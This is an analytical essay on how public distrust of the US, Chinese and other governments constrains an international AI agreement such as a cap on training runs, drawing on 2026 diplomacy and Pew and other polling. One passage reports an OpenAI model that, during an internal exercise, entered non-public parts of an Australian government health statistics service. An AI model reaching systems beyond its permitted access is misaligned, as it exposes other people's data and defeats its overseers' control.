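# Public trust in foreign governments as a constraint on international AI agreements

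## What trust in a foreign government has to do with an AI agreement

Trust in a foreign government is a person's expectation that it will keep its promises or handle a given matter well. This matters for AI policy because governments, especially those of the United States and China, have begun to discuss agreements on advanced AI while many of their citizens distrust the other governments involved. People who study diplomacy disagree about how much this distrust limits what governments can agree to.

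Suppose the United States and China signed a treaty that required each government to cap the size of its developers' AI training runs. In a training run, a developer produces a model by processing data on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The run's size is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act uses this measure, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations needs closer oversight. A data centre hosting a run over the cap would look much like any other from outside, and the side that cheated might gain a lead that the other could not easily make up. So signing makes sense for a government only if it expects the other to keep to the cap, or expects to find out in time if it doesn't.

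The groups that would have to accept an agreement have very different information. Negotiators meet their counterparts and read intelligence reports. American senators, who would vote on the treaty, can ask for classified briefings, but they also answer to voters, who get most of their information from politicians and the news. In China, a treaty of this weight would go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, but in practice the leadership would decide, so the Chinese public has less influence over the outcome than the American public.

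An AI agreement between the US and China would also depend on the publics of third countries. A Chinese developer can rent computing power abroad, which is why the US Commerce Department moved in November 2026 to restrict advanced chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities use, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A cap that covered only American and Chinese territory would miss those data centres. The countries that host them would have to join, and their governments would need to persuade voters to accept rules written in Washington and Beijing.

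### Kinds of trust

The trust that bears most directly on the cap is the expectation that the other government will keep its promise. Surveys ask about this less often than about favourability, which is whether a respondent has a good or bad opinion of a country. People's answers to the two questions can differ. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that, by the White House's account, China agreed in September 2026 to buy at least 10 million metric tons of coal in each of the next two years. An American who thinks badly of the Chinese government may still expect it to keep that promise, because the deliveries are easy to count. A Canadian may like the United States but doubt that it would stay in any treaty past the next election.

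Pollsters also ask whether people have confidence in a particular leader. The results can change a lot when the leader changes, but a cap on training runs would have to outlast several presidents to be of much use.

A government can also intend to keep an agreement and fail to. The cap would bind companies, so it would hold only if each government could see what its own developers were doing and stop them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, entered parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records of individual patients. No government broke a promise, but someone who thinks the US government is perfectly honest could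 still doubt, after such an incident, that it can hold its companies to a cap. Pollsters gauge this kind of trust by asking whether people trust a given country to regulate AI effectively.

How much a country must trust the other side to keep its promises depends on the stakes. Let B be what the country gains if both sides keep the cap, and L what it loses if it keeps the cap while the other side secretly breaks it, both measured against having no treaty. Let p be the probability it assigns to the other side keeping the cap. Signing is better than not signing when pB > (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p > L / (B + L). If the loss from a secret breach would be three times the gain from a working treaty, p has to exceed 75%.

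Verification lets one party to an agreement find out whether another is keeping it, and it mainly reduces L. A country that learns of a breach within weeks can resume its own training and so loses less. If L falls to the size of B, a p just over 50% is enough. Verification may also raise p, since a government that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. Arms control treaties have relied both on inspectors inside the other side's facilities and on a state's own satellites and sensors. Monitoring with satellites and sensors is harder for AI, because a satellite image can show a data centre but not what is running in it.

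### The two-level game

A government is made up of people who may hold different values of p. The standard account of how domestic opinion affects diplomacy is *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) by the American political scientist Robert Putnam, which describes international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables at once. At one table they bargain with foreign counterparts. At the other they face the people at home whose consent they need, who may be legislators, ministries, interest groups or the public. Putnam called the range of agreements that would win enough support at home a country's win-set. An agreement is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

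Suppose the two sides have agreed on the cap and only have to decide how many inspections a year each may make of the other's data centres. Two-thirds of the US Senate will back any treaty that allows at least six. The Chinese leadership worries that inspectors will steal secrets and will accept at most eight, so the two sides could agree on six, seven or eight. If American trust in the Chinese government then falls and the Senate wants at least nine, no deal is possible, even though neither side has changed its mind about the dangers of AI and the negotiators may get on as well as ever. Distrust on the Chinese side would have the same effect by lowering the maximum China will accept.

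A narrow win-set can also help a negotiator. If the Senate will take nothing below eight, the American negotiator can truthfully say so, and China has to accept eight or have no agreement. Putnam took this point from the economist Thomas Schelling. It gives leaders a reason to play up distrust at home while they bargain, though they risk eliminating the overlap between the two sides' win-sets. Putnam also distinguished breaking an agreement out of self-interest from failing to deliver because one's own side refuses, which he called involuntary defection. A Chinese negotiator might trust the American president completely and still doubt that the Senate will approve the agreement.

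The size of a win-set also depends on what people expect to happen without a deal. A senator who thinks an uncapped race would probably end in catastrophe may accept four inspections where a less worried colleague demands nine. Much of the disagreement about public distrust and AI is about whether fear of the technology would widen the win-set faster than distrust of the other government narrows it.

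### How public opinion can bind a government

Public distrust affects an agreement only if it influences someone who can stop it. In the United States, the most visible way this can happen is through treaty ratification, which requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. If all 100 vote, 34 can block a treaty.

A president who expects to lose votes over a deal may never propose it, and a successor who campaigned against it can withdraw the country from it. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002 without asking the Senate.

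Ordinary legislation matters more for AI than it did for missiles, because governments own missiles while private companies do nearly all the large training runs. To enforce the cap, a US agency would need legal power over those companies, and Congress would probably have to pass a statute to grant it. That takes a majority in both houses and, in most cases, 60 senators to end debate. Congress can also bar cooperation by withholding money. Since 2011 it has attached the Wolf Amendment to NASA's funding, which stops NASA from working bilaterally with the Chinese government unless it meets special conditions. A similar clause could keep American inspectors or testing laboratories from working with Chinese ones, even if a treaty called for it.

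A president can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that the Constitution requires for treaties by using an executive agreement, an international commitment that the president makes alone or under authority Congress has already granted by statute. A group of 34 senators cannot block such an agreement by voting against it. But Congress can still refuse the money or the enabling law, and the next president can drop the agreement on the first day in office. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 also forbids the executive to commit the country to militarily significant limits on its armaments except by treaty or with further legislation. No court has tested whether a cap on AI training would count as such a limit.

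Leaders can ask even less of their legislatures by making no formal agreement, as the United States and China have done on AI in 2026. Their commitments appear in fact sheets, official summaries of meetings and television interviews.

### Where AI diplomacy stands in December 2026

American and Chinese officials held an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in 2026 the two governments added AI to their trade negotiations. On 24 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry announced that a recent round of trade talks in the United States had included the first AI dialogue under those negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That week, Chinese President Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit. The White House announced afterwards that the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on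 risks and benefits, that the next exchange would come "by November 2026", and that they would establish a channel for communicating about incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gave the same terms but used the name AI.

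The incident channel is the most concrete thing the US and China have agreed on, but its rules are still missing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries would use their dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes found nothing public on who would staff the line, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information and warned that distrust between the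 governments could delay progress.

The channel has no verification mechanism. It relies on each government choosing to report its own incidents, and the other has no agreed way to learn of unreported ones. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November dialogue should settle which incidents count, how quickly a government must report them, and what should happen if it does not. In his Caixin opinion column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri pointed out that incident alerts help only after something has gone wrong, and argued that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

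Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's account, reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a secondary account of the interview.

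The next day Bessent went further, telling the business channel CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second promise is narrower, since many military decisions are not major actions. The Xinhua account does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Neither has announced any means of checking it, and checking would be hard because an outside observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program approved it. In the CNBC interview, AsiaOne reported, Bessent also called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Distrust has not stopped the two governments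 from making joint announcements, but either would lose little if the other ignored what they have announced.

It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. The Korea Times thought the White House was probably referring to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, where they did discuss AI. But neither Xinhua's account of that meeting nor Bessent's description of the trip includes a separate session of officials, and Caixin's column of 24 November still described the dialogue as set for that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

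Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The Next Web reported in "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026) that the signatories promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Outside testing comes closer to verification than anything in the US-China arrangements, since someone other than the developer would examine the model. But "where appropriate" appears to let the signatories decide when outside testing happens, and testing a company's model would not show whether a government was keeping its word.

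Al Jazeera's "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year" (November 2026) reports that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. That oversight is only a request for now, but it could include real verification, depending on the overseers' powers.

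No AI agreement between the United States and China has yet seriously tested how much public distrust matters, and people who expect such a test disagree about the result. The most pessimistic think distrust rules out any binding agreement, because no leader could win support for one from a public that expects the other side to cheat. Others think distrust only raises the amount of verification an agreement needs, as it did in arms control. A third group doubts that polls matter much, since voters tend to follow their leaders on foreign policy and a determined president can change their minds. Still others, looking at climate diplomacy, conclude that governments should write loose agreements in which each country sets its own targets, so that little trust is needed.

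## How much people trust the United States, China and the European Union

The most detailed figures on whom people trust with AI come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In early 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the EU, the US, China and their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. Respondents could answer a lot, some, not too much, none at all or not sure, and Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, counted the first two answers as trust. A median of 53% of adults trusted the EU, 37% the US and 27% China. Median distrust was 60% for China, 48% for the US and 34% for the EU. Each median is the middle of the 25 national percentages, so every country counts equally whatever its population.

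The survey covered 28,333 adults outside the US between 8 January and 26 April 2025, by telephone in 13 mostly wealthy countries, face to face in ten others and through an online panel in Australia. It also covered 3,605 Americans in the last week of March, nearly all of them online.

The national figures differ so much that few countries are close to the medians. The table shows the percentage of people in selected countries who have a lot of trust or some trust, using figures from Poushter and colleagues.

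| Country | Own country | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Poland | 53 | 44 | 37 | 13 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| South Korea | 55 | 53 | 58 | 21 |
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Israel | 72 | 54 | 70 | 22 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| South Africa | 64 | 42 | 50 | 57 |
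| Mexico | 50 | 35 | 24 | 38 |
| 25-country median | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |

Trust in China on AI ranged from 7% in Japan to 79% in Nigeria. The highest figure in Europe was 43%, in Hungary. Even in early 2025, more people trusted China than the US, by at least four points, in Indonesia, South Africa, Turkey, Mexico and Argentina.

More people trusted the EU than the US or China in 13 of the 25 countries, nine of them in Europe. Trust in the EU varied among its members, from about seven in ten people in Germany and the Netherlands to about four in ten in Greece and Italy. Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act had not yet taken effect when Pew asked, so respondents were relying on the EU's reputation, or their general feeling about it, more than on any record of regulating AI. Americans were nearly evenly split on the EU, with 43% trusting it and 40% not.

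### Who trusts whom

People who like a country or the EU are more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the US trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those with an unfavourable view. For China, the figures in Turkey were 55% and 21%. In Poland, 61% of people who liked the EU trusted it on AI, against 17% of those who disliked it. Pew found the same link for China in all 25 countries surveyed, and for the US in every country except the US, where it did not make the comparison.

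I think many respondents' general feeling about a government is more likely to shape their view of how it handles technology than the reverse, because they know little about AI regulation. Kenya is the clearest case. There, 49% of respondents said they had heard or read nothing about AI, but only about 20% declined to judge whether the US could regulate it. So at least about 29% judged the regulation of something they had never heard of before the interviewer described it.

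More people have a favourable opinion of the US and China than trust them to regulate AI. Pew has asked about general opinion of both every year since 2023 in 20 of these countries. In 2025 the median favourable share in those 20 was 48% for the US and 38% for China. The median shares trusting them to regulate AI, worked out from the national figures, were 35% and 28%. Part of the gap arises because the AI question offered "not sure" as an answer and the favourability question did not. Among Americans, 21% had a favourable opinion of China in spring 2025, while 13% trusted it to regulate AI.

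Age affects trust in China more than trust in the US or the EU. In 19 countries, adults under 35 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to trust China on AI. In Spain, 54% of the younger group trusted China, compared with 21% of the older group. In the US, the figures were 19% and 9%. In several of these countries, older people were also more likely to say they were unsure, which accounts for some of the gap. Distrust of China will slowly weaken if young people keep their views as they age, but not if they grow warier as their parents did, and it is impossible to tell which will happen from a single survey.

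Trust in the US on AI differs by political ideology. In 15 countries, people on the ideological right trusted the US on AI more than people on the left did, by 53% to 15% in Australia and 45% to 21% in Spain. Turkey was an exception, with more trust on the left. Among Americans, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted their own country on AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Fieldwork began twelve days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, so a good part of this divide probably reflects opinions of Trump, and it could reverse under a Democratic president.

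Trust in the EU shows the opposite divide in much of Europe. Among Germans with a favourable view of the far-right party Alternative for Germany, 43% trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of other Germans. In 19 countries, people with more education also trusted the EU more.

### Opinion of the US and China in 2026

General opinion of the US and China has changed a lot since Pew asked the AI question. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) compares views of the two powers using a Pew survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries outside the US, conducted between 8 February and 13 May 2026. In the 20 countries with yearly data, the median share with a favourable view of the US fell from 58% in 2023 to 36% in 2026, while China's rose from 32% to 46%. Most of the US decline came in the last two years.

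Opinion of the countries' leaders shifted in the same direction. In the same 20 countries, the median share of people with confidence in Xi Jinping to do the right thing in world affairs rose from 19% in 2023 to 31%, while the share with confidence in the US president fell from 54% under Joe Biden to 21% under Trump. Across all 36 countries the medians are slightly higher, at 34% for Xi and 23% for Trump (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026, *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*). About two-thirds of people in a typical country therefore do not express confidence even in Xi.

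*Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (Silver, Schulman and colleagues, 2026) reports that China now has a higher favourable rating than the US in 25 countries, and Xi a higher rating than Trump in 22. Some of the countries that have switched are old American allies. In Canada, the share of people with a favourable view of the US fell from 57% in 2023 to 33% in 2026, while the share with a favourable view of China rose from 14% to 44%.

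The US is still ahead in six countries:

| Country | Favourable to US | Favourable to China |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 81 | 19 |
| Japan | 50 | 11 |
| India | 45 | 23 |
| South Korea | 45 | 28 |
| Philippines | 56 | 40 |
| Poland | 49 | 39 |

Four of these are Asian countries with reasons to worry about Chinese power, such as the territorial disputes that Japan, India and the Philippines have with China. Only the Philippines and Israel have a clear majority that likes the US. South Koreans' confidence in Trump has also fallen. In 2025 about twice as many had confidence in him as in Xi (33% to 15%), but in 2026 the two were about level.

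Silver and colleagues found that favourable views of China were more common in countries with lower income per person, with a correlation of −0.50. Singapore is an exception, a rich country where 73% of people view China favourably. This matters for an AI agreement because a cap on training runs would need the cooperation of some of the countries where China is most popular. In Malaysia, where companies have built a large cluster of data centres in the state of Johor, 75% of people view China favourably and 19% view the US favourably. A Malaysian government would find it harder to justify to its public letting American inspectors into those data centres than Chinese ones.

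The US still leads China on one question, whether the government respects the personal freedoms of its people. Across the 36 countries, a median of 39% said the US government does, and 26% said China's does. That lead is also shrinking. In Sweden, the share who said the US government respects its people's freedoms fell from 61% in 2021 to 27%.

Other pollsters broadly agree on the ordering but not on every trend. In Ipsos' *The Iran Conflict* (2026), an average of 50% of respondents across 31 countries expected China to have a positive impact on the world over the next decade, compared with 39% for the US. Ruberry's *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership* (2026) described a September survey in which trust in both countries' leadership was falling, whereas Pew found that confidence in Xi was rising. "Leadership" may have meant the countries' role in the world rather than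 their presidents, which would make the two results easier to reconcile.

### Has anyone repeated the AI question?

Pew asked again in 2026 about trust to regulate AI, and published the results in the report introduced by Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). According to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), a median of 43% across seven middle-income countries trusted China to regulate AI, against 35% for the US and 34% for the EU. China was the most trusted of the three in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

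The differences between these figures and the 2025 medians (27% for China, 37% for the United States and 53% for the EU) almost certainly reflect a different set of countries, not a sharp fall in trust in the EU and a sharp rise for China. CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster, reports that Pew asked the question in 12 places. Exactly 12 of the 37 places in Pew's 2026 survey were missing from the 2025 one, including all five where China came first. Pew therefore probably asked the question only in those 12, to extend its coverage, in which case no country has results from both years to compare.

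Current trust on AI in the original 25 countries can only be inferred. In the 20 countries with yearly data, favourability of the US fell by 12 points between 2025 and 2026, while China's rose by eight. If trust on AI shifted even half as much, China would now be about level with the US in those countries, or slightly ahead.

Some evidence counts against that guess. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 18,000 people in 15 countries by the polling firm Public First. Most respondents thought China was ahead of the US in AI capability, but China still trailed on trust. People may have warmed to China as a country faster than they have come to trust it with AI. The 15 countries may also be less friendly to China than others. I lean towards thinking the gap in trust on AI has narrowed a good deal since early 2025 without closing everywhere,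 but no published survey settles this.

### What Americans think of China

US opinion matters more than any cross-national median for a treaty that the US Senate would have to approve. Americans are among the least trusting of China on AI. In March 2025, 76% distrusted China to regulate the technology, and 49% chose "no trust at all".

Americans' general opinion of China has softened since 2023. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) reports that 27% viewed China favourably in spring 2026, up from 14% in 2023, and 17% had confidence in Xi, up from 8%. In January 2026, 28% called China an enemy of the US, down from 42% in spring 2024, while 60% called it a competitor and 10% a partner.

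This is a real change, but from a very low base. About half of Americans had a favourable opinion of China in telephone polls in 2011, though Pew warns against closely comparing its older telephone polls with its online ones. Americans have also become less confident in their own president's judgement on China. In spring 2026, 39% were confident that Trump could make good decisions on China policy, down from 45% in August 2025, when Pew asked about "wise" rather than "good" decisions.

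Many Americans also think the US is behind China in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the US was, and 33% were not sure. Someone who thinks China is ahead might support a cap because it would limit China, or oppose it for fear that it would keep the US in second place.

### Surveys inside China

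No comparable data exist on public opinion in China, where Pew last polled in 2016. Foreign organisations running surveys there must work through a licensed Chinese firm and get official approval, which limits who can ask and what they can ask about.

The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing regularly surveys Chinese opinion on foreign policy. In the round it released in 2023, about six in ten respondents had an unfavourable view of the United States. The Carter Center, founded by former US president Jimmy Carter, has also surveyed Chinese opinion with Emory University. These surveys mostly measure general feeling about the US, as Pew's do in other countries, and their samples lean towards people who are easy to reach online.

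A bigger worry is whether people in China answer honestly. Political scientists test this with list experiments. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, then ask each person only how many they agree with. Nobody reveals a view on the sensitive statement, but the difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agree with it.

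Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used list experiments in an online survey in China and found that direct questions overstated support for the government by about 25 percentage points (*Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States*, 2019). Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick later found in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* that support for the Communist Party was above 90% when they asked directly and between 50% and 70% in list experiments.

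Those experiments were about the Chinese government, and giving an opinion about the United States is probably less dangerous. People still feel pressure to agree with the official line, though, and that line changes. When state media are attacking Washington, a person who likes the US has a reason to keep quiet about it, and that reason weakens when the two presidents are exchanging state visits. A Chinese survey that found warmer views of the US after the 2026 summits could reflect a change of mind, a change in what feels safe to say, or both. I would give some weight to a large majority in such a survey, but very little to a shift of a few points.

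The gap in the data matters less for China than it would for a democracy, because the Chinese public has little say over ratification. The leadership mostly needs to know whether a deal would provoke open anger, and polls of general favourability are a poor guide to that.

### Medians and populations

The median across the 25 countries in the 2025 survey gives Sweden the same weight as India, which has roughly two-fifths of their combined population. In India, 64% of people trusted the US on AI and 44% trusted the EU. Weighting the countries by population puts the US ahead of the EU, at about 52% to 47%, with China last at about 33%.

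The choice of countries also affects the result. Ten of the 25 are European, and Europeans are the most likely to prefer the EU to the US. Without those ten and the US itself, the median across the remaining 14 countries is 48.5% for the EU and 45.5% for the US, a gap of three points, compared with 16 across Pew's full list. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* therefore overstates Pew's figures when it says that people "globally" trust the EU more than the US or China. That is true in Europe, Canada and Australia, but elsewhere it depends on the country.

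Weighting results by population shows how many people hold a view, while a median across countries better shows what a typical government faces at home. For an AI agreement, the figures that matter are usually those for the countries that would have to sign it, host inspectors or enforce it, so the table of national results is more useful than any summary of it.

### A war during fieldwork

The United States and Israel launched air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, when Pew Research Center had just begun interviewing in a few countries and had not yet started in the rest. In every country, most or all of the interviews took place after the strikes. Pew's *What happens when war breaks out in the middle of a survey* (2026) explains how its researchers checked whether the strikes affected the results.

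The researchers used statistical regression to estimate how the chance of a favourable answer changed with the date of the interview, holding constant age, gender, education and, where they had it, political ideology. They could not simply compare one week's answers with the next, because a sample of about 1,000 people includes too few interviewed in any given week. The people interviewers reach late in a survey may also differ from those they reach early.

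Opinion of the US fell significantly during fieldwork in Greece, India, Italy, Kenya, South Korea, Sri Lanka, Sweden and Thailand. It did not change significantly in Germany and Spain, where it was already low. It rose slightly in Pakistan, where interviews began on 8 April, days before Islamabad hosted the first peace talks between the US and Iran.

This method probably understates the war's effect. It can detect a decline from one week of the war to the next, but not a sudden drop at the start, because most countries have no interviews from before 28 February for comparison. In nearly all the Muslim-majority places, fieldwork began only after Ramadan, when people had already had several weeks to react.

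It is hard to say how much of the 2026 fall in favourability towards the US was caused by the Iran war. The median had already dropped ten points between 2023 and 2025, before any strikes on Iran, so the war can't explain the whole decline since 2023. It could explain much of the 12-point fall in the last year, and if so, opinion of the US may partly recover, as it did after George W. Bush's presidency and the Iraq war. Polling during a war is therefore weak evidence of the level of trust over the life of an AI agreement meant to last decades.

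### What the questions leave out

None of these polls measures whether people trust another government to keep to a treaty, the kind of trust that matters most for a cap on training runs. The question on confidence in leaders is whether Xi or Trump will "do the right thing regarding world affairs", and a respondent may think the right thing is to leave a bad agreement. Pew's question about whether a country is a reliable partner comes closer, but it covers trade and defence as well as treaties.

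The AI question is about how well a government would regulate AI in its own country. Someone might reasonably think that the Chinese government, which controls its companies tightly, would regulate AI very effectively inside China but cheat on any treaty that got in its way. That person would probably answer "a lot of trust", so the answer doesn't measure whether people expect a government to keep a treaty. Pew also didn't define "effectively", so people could take it to mean keeping the public safe, helping the economy or keeping the government in control.

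Pollsters could easily ask about compliance directly. They could describe a cap that the US and China had both signed, ask how likely China would be, from 0 to 100, to break it secretly, and then ask the same about the US. Subtracting each answer from 100 would give something close to p, the probability of compliance.

The existing figures can't be used as p, because they measure how many people trust a country, while p is how likely a person thinks the country is to comply. If 27% of a country's public trusts China, everyone there might think China is 60% likely to keep its word, with some calling that "some trust" and most calling it "not too much". Or 27% might be sure that China would comply and the rest sure that it would cheat. At the 75% threshold from the earlier example, the first public would reject the cap unanimously and the second by nearly three to one. If inspections lowered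 the threshold to 50%, everyone in the first public would accept the cap, but opposition in the second wouldn't change.

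## The view that distrust rules out a binding AI agreement

The most pessimistic view is that public distrust makes a binding AI agreement impossible. On this view, American voters do not believe that China would keep to a limit on AI, so they will oppose any treaty that sets one, and their opposition will stop the Senate from ratifying it. The conclusion depends on all three claims, and researchers can test each one against polls or history.

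Politicians usually make only the claim about China, not the rest of the argument. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might carry on while the United States stopped. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted a slowdown for the same reason. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) lists Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks among those who argue that regulation would make America lose its technological lead.

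These are all arguments against the United States holding back alone. A treaty would oblige China to hold back too, so they count against a treaty only if China would break it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he called the hope for a safety treaty fanciful. He argued that two governments that feared advanced AI would also see that a lead of a few months might be decisive, so each would be tempted to break out of the treaty and would expect the other to do the same. His argument does not depend on Chinese officials being unusually dishonest. In the terms used earlier, he thinks L, the loss from a secret breach, is enormous. If L is 20 times B, the gain from a working treaty, signing makes sense only for someone more than 95% sure that the other side will comply.

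Other sceptics point to China's record of keeping agreements. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Three years later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond those terms, but added that intrusions had dropped sharply after the agreement. The economist Chad Bown calculated that China also bought less than 60% of the American exports it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021 under a trade deal, although the pandemic began within weeks of the signing.

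### Do Americans expect China to cheat?

A poll by the New Majority Project, a conservative American polling group linked to the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit AI development, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Only 4% had a great deal of trust that it would comply.

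The poll dates from July 2024 at the latest, and no pollster seems to have repeated the question. Americans have warmed to China somewhat since then, so distrust could be lower today. Asking about the "Chinese Communist Party" also probably draws more distrust than asking about "China". But Pew found almost the same level of distrust in March 2025 when it asked Americans about regulating AI and used the word "China".

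Americans distrust China more on AI than on some other subjects. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a survey of 1,068 US citizens in May, 53% said American companies should not share AI research with Chinese companies and 10% said they should. For medical research, 39% favoured sharing and 31% opposed it. Although 54% of respondents called China unfriendly or an enemy, 35% wanted a closer relationship with it and 15% wanted a more distant one.

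Americans also tend to think the Chinese government could enforce an agreement if it wanted to. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 people by YouGov and the conservative think tank American Compass (2026), 70% said the Communist Party controls both China's private firms and its military. Someone who believes this will worry less about a Chinese developer evading its government than about an American developer doing so, but will also assume that any Chinese breach was deliberate.

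The claim that most Americans expect China to cheat is therefore probably true, in the loose sense that most say they don't trust it to comply. But the 74% figure, like Pew's figures, does not measure how likely each person thinks a breach is.

### Do people who expect cheating oppose a treaty?

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 2,509 adults in February 2026 whether the United States should work with other nations to create a treaty regulating large-scale AI programs. The program's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that 77% were in favour, including 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. Support among independents must have been lower, since the overall figure is below either party's.

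If 77% of people favour such a treaty and 74% don't trust China's ruling party to keep one, at least 51% must hold both views. The two surveys are more than a year apart, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the overlap could be small only if distrust collapsed between the surveys, and nothing in the other polls suggests that it did.

Unlike in an ordinary poll, the program's respondents read a briefing, then arguments for and against a proposal, and rate how convincing they find each argument before giving their own view. Experts from each side of the debate check the text beforehand, according to the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes an earlier round. The results show what people think after some balanced reading, which is useful for a subject most of them know little about.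 In a real ratification fight, voters would get their arguments from adverts and politicians they already support, and few would hear both sides equally.

The published wording of the treaty question does not mention China. Some respondents may have pictured an agreement among allies, or a United Nations treaty, without thinking of any particular rival. Respondents can also more easily agree to "work with other nations to create" a treaty than to ratify a finished text that imposes burdens. The 77% is good evidence that Americans like the idea of international rules for AI, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a cap on training runs agreed with China.

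A question about a different treaty comes closer to testing the effect of concerns about cheating. In the summer of 2025 the program asked 1,202 adults about a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose to fire on a target without a human decision. Its questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described a treaty under which members would disclose how their weapons use AI and let a UN agency inspect them. One argument against it was that countries which "sign and violate the treaty" would gain an advantage over those that kept it. Sixty per cent found that argument convincing, including 65% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. After hearing all the arguments, 74% still favoured the treaty.

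So at least 34% of respondents found the case against the treaty convincing and supported the treaty anyway. Some of them may not have been convinced by the point about cheating, because the same passage also argued that AI weapons could be more accurate than humans and would keep soldiers safer. Support had also fallen from 81% in 2024. Still, most people who accepted an argument that included cheating did not treat it as decisive. Inspections may be part of the reason, but the survey described the same treaty to everyone, so it can't show how much difference they made.

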